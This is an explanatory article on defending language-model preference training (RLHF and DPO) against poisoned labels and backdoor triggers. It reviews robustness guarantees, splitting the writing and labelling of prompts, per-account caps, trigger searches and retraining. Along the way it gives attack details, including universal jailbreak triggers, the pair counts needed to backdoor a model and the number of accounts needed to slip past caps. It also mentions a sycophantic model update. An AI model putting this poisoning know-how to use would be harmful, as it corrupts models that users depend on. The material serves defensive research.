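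The researchers believe they are the first to design DPO methods for deliberately flipped preference labels. Most of the evidence for the older methods comes from random flips, which are the easiest kind to correct.

### What a guarantee covers

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who reads the finished dataset and can change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including the answers as well as the labels.

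The defence fits a reward model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of pairs that the model explains best, and refits the model to those. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. When the data cover some features poorly, many reward models fit almost equally well, so the defence looks for the language model that does best under the least favourable of them.

Mandal and colleagues prove upper limits on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. How fast these limits grow with ε depends on how well the honest data cover the features that matter.

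| Condition on the data | Limit grows roughly as | If ε falls from 4% to 1%, the limit falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pairs differ in every feature often enough | ε | 25% |
| The data cover the average features of the best model's answers | √ε | 50% |
| The best model's answers don't vary much more than the data in any direction | ε^(1/4) | 71% |

The last two conditions are both weaker than the first, but they can't be directly compared with each other. All three results assume a large dataset. Once the dataset is that large, more data helps only if it lowers ε.

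The strongest guarantee requires the data's coverage of every feature to be at least five times ε. A trigger fails this condition because no honest pair contains it, so the honest data's coverage of it is zero. The guarantee would also not cover the saboteur who supplied 1% of all labels. The condition would require 5% coverage in that case, but if each subject has its own feature, coverage of introducing pets would be about 1.7%, the subject's share of the data.

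The weaker conditions don't require coverage of everything, but the limits apply to average performance. A backdoor that only the attacker uses barely changes the average, so a model could satisfy the guarantee and still have a backdoor.

The limits are also far too loose to be useful for a language model. The second grows with the number of features to the power of 1.5. For the smallest model in the label-flipping experiments, which has 3,072 features, this gives about 17,000 when ε is 1%, leaving out the limit's other factors. Under the assumptions, no answer can score above about 55. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a simple grid world, and describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging.

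### Dividing the work

Changing who does what can stop some attacks that no loss function can. The first option is to have one person write each prompt and another label the answers. This stops a lone evaluator who uses a trigger or picks a neglected subject, because other people label the prompts. Even if 5% of evaluators shared a trigger, honest people would still label about 95% of the triggered prompts. In the toy model, the safer answer would win

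0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of those comparisons, close to the normal 80%. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer would be unaffected, because that rule works on anyone's prompts.

Having one person write the prompt and another choose between the answers takes more time. Anthropic's workers continued the conversation from the answer they chose, so the writer would still have to choose one. If a second person's choice were then used for training, the developer would pay two people to read the same answers, and the second might misunderstand what the writer wanted. Showing private chats to a second person would raise the same privacy problem as showing them to a panel. OpenAI's contractors already label other people's prompts, so the arrangement is practical, but Rando and Tramèr, who suggested it, did not test it.

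Developers who use a separate reward model can also use different prompts for policy optimisation than for training the reward model. This should keep most triggers away from the language model, but it doesn't help with DPO or against attacks without a trigger. For example, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will do so on new prompts too.

New prompts are easy to produce if a language model writes them, as one did for nearly three quarters of the prompts Anthropic used at this stage. But they may be less realistic than the ones people wrote to provoke the model. A developer could keep the human prompts by dividing evaluators into two groups and training a reward model on each group's labels. Each reward model would score answers only to the other group's prompts, so prompts containing one group's trigger would be scored by a reward model that had not been trained on that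 trigger. However, each reward model would have only half the data, and an attacker with accounts in both groups could get round the division. Rando and Tramèr did not test separate prompts, so it is unclear how much protection they would give.

A third measure is to cap each evaluator's share of the labels on any subject. With a cap of 5%, someone who always picks *b* could reduce a 70% preference for *a* only to 66.5%. Reversing the preference would take six such accounts, or two if honest evaluators were split 55 to 45. The cap therefore protects well against one saboteur but much less against a small group on a contested subject.

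It also requires at least 20 evaluators on every subject. Where there are fewer, the developer must recruit more or discard honest work, often from the few people who know the subject well. Someone also has to decide how broadly to define a subject. If "pets" is a single subject, a saboteur can still dominate the labels on introducing a dog to a cat. But treating every unusual phrase as its own subject would lead the developer to flag many people who simply have a favourite expression. Asking someone else to relabel the affected prompts would waste less than deleting them.

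A cap on the total number of pairs each account can submit is easier to enforce. If OpenAI's 2022 limit of 200 prompts per customer were applied to evaluators, an attacker would need 11 accounts to submit the 2,130 pairs that backdoored a language model through PPO, but only two to submit the 212 pairs that corrupted the reward model. The closest thing to a test is the Chatbot Arena simulation of account limits, which measures the attacker's costs in rigging a ranking but not the effect on a trained model.

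### Searching the finished model for a trigger

If these precautions fail, a developer can look for a backdoor after training. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in which entrants had to find universal jailbreak triggers in several poisoned language models. The organisers released the models and datasets, which they call the first such collection, so other researchers can test search methods against known backdoors. The entrants had an advantage over a developer because they knew the models contained backdoors.

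Trying every possible trigger works only for very short ones. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a developer could try each one and would find a trigger such as the single dollar sign that worked on the reward model. But there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

A backdoor is probably easier to find in the reward model than in the language model, since the developer only needs to check whether a phrase reverses the reward model's scores on existing pairs. Even at the lowest poisoning rate in the SUDO experiments, about 25 test pairs would usually reveal the drop in the 7B reward model's accuracy, although a developer who tried thousands of phrases would have to recheck many false alarms. The test could reveal a backdoor even when it was too weak to carry over to the language model.

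A language model can also guess at triggers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, used Llama 3.3 70B to repair text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews:

1. Find the category that the attacker wants the classifier to choose. Its confidence changes unusually fast on poisoned examples early in training.
2. Show Llama texts from that category and ask it to describe any suspicious pattern.
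3. Have Llama insert the pattern into clean texts, check whether the classifier changes its answer, and refine the description.
4. Add the pattern to the training texts, keep their original categories, and retrain.

Across 12 combinations of attack and dataset, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 93% to 14%, while average accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%. Some repairs reduced accuracy on clean text by much more than the average, in one case from 91% to 70%.

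These results may not carry over to preference data. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a small model from 2018, and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues also tried rates from 10% to 40%. But the attacks on preference data need 5% or less, which would give Llama far fewer poisoned texts to learn from. A chat model also has no fixed list of categories to search for the attacker's target.

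The wider literature on backdoor defences has similar gaps. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defence papers published since 2018. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and had almost never tested defences against attackers who knew about them. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, all with image classifiers, Abad and colleagues found that the same defence could do well in one setup and badly in another. Nearly 60% of the defences act only after training, which they argue neglects earlier stages where a defence could be more effective. For human feedback, those stages include deciding who writes and labels each prompt.

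### Retraining on trusted data

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still retrain the model on data from people it trusts. In the earlier experiments, training on clean data after the poisoned data largely removed some backdoors planted during fine-tuning, but only slowly weakened one planted during pretraining.

Retraining works better if the developer knows the trigger and can put it in the trusted data, as the counterexamples to the German-language attack showed. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no easy way to check that the backdoor is gone.

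Damage from attacks without a trigger is easier to repair. If poisoned labels have taught the model to give answers that are too long or too flattering, any trusted pair that shows the opposite preference helps to correct this, and the developer can measure progress on ordinary prompts. At three minutes a pair, 1,000 trusted pairs would take 50 hours. Using these pairs gives the trusted group's tastes more influence on the model, so the group should be varied.

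The surest repair is to remove the suspect evaluators' labels and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on them. To do this, the developer must have recorded who supplied each label and kept earlier versions of the model. Restoring an earlier version is also the quickest way to protect users, and OpenAI did this after its sycophantic update, but the next version will have the same fault if it is trained on the same labels.

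### What companies disclose about user feedback

Rando and Tramèr warn that bad labels may be harder to remove if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chatbot users. Companies have published little detail on how they deal with this. OpenAI's statements about the sycophantic update, for example, do not describe any screening for dishonest ratings.

Secrecy has some value, since an attacker who knows the cap on each account can stay just below it. But a company could publish how much poisoned feedback its filters missed in a test without revealing how they work. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's defences would stop the attacks that researchers have demonstrated.
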